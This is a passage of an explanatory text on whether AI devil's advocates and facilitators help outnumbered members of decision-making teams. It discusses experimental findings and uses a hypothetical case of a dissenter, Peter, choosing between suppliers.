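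Most participants received both a summary and a counterargument, so the experiment cannot show which one improved the decisions. Facilitated groups exchanged about 60% more messages endorsing a choice than groups without a facilitator, so the counterarguments clearly did not stop groups from agreeing. Words were divided about as unequally among members with a facilitator as without one. The groups had no senior or junior members, and the facilitator did not defend any particular person, so the results provide little evidence on whether it would help someone in Peter's position.

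### When the imbalance comes from attitudes to AI

Lee and colleagues created a power imbalance through rank, pay and numbers, regardless of what members thought of AI. They tested a remedy for that imbalance, but they did not show that differing views of an AI cause a power imbalance, or that the same remedy would correct one that arose that way.

Using AI to support an outnumbered member could work quite differently if the member is outnumbered because of attitudes to AI. Suppose Ruth and two colleagues adopt an AI's recommendation of supplier A, and Peter opposes them because he thinks AI should have no say. The team then adds an AI devil's advocate that argues for supplier B. Peter weakens his case for keeping AI out of the decision if he welcomes its support, and he is still alone if he rejects it. His colleagues might switch to B because they defer to the new AI as readily as they did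 to the old one, in which case Peter would get the supplier he wanted without gaining any influence.

An AI's support helps a junior member most when their colleagues take AI seriously, but an AI can also most easily gain too much influence in these teams. When colleagues ignore the AI, as some seniors did in the relay groups, a junior who has spoken through it loses a chance to persuade them in person. Even people who don't generally dislike AI may tire of one that keeps objecting. One senior in Lee and colleagues' study found the AI useful at first but increasingly ignored it.

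An AI that speaks for one member also gains influence of its own. Lee and colleagues' AI posted about one message in nine and chose which weakness in the majority's view to raise. When it relayed a junior member's objection, it also chose the wording. One participant asked who would be responsible if the AI's argument changed the decision. Senior members could also use this kind of relay to make their own view appear to have independent support.

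Researchers would have to track the junior's own facts and arguments separately from the AI's to find out whether the junior gained influence. They would also need to compare teams whose lone dissenter trusts AI with teams whose lone dissenter does not. Some of these teams could have a second human dissenter instead of the AI, a comparison the relay researchers propose. If the second human made the same arguments as the AI but helped the junior more, the AI's low standing would be a likely reason.

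Alternatively, the AI could encourage the junior member privately and let them speak for themselves. Córdova and colleagues' private facilitators led to as many correct choices as the shared one, but only about a quarter of members with a private facilitator received a prompt to contribute more, so this result does not test private encouragement. In Peter's case, the AI could privately suggest that he mention A's late deliveries. His colleagues would then hear the objection from him and could ask what he knows, but he would still have to risk raising it.
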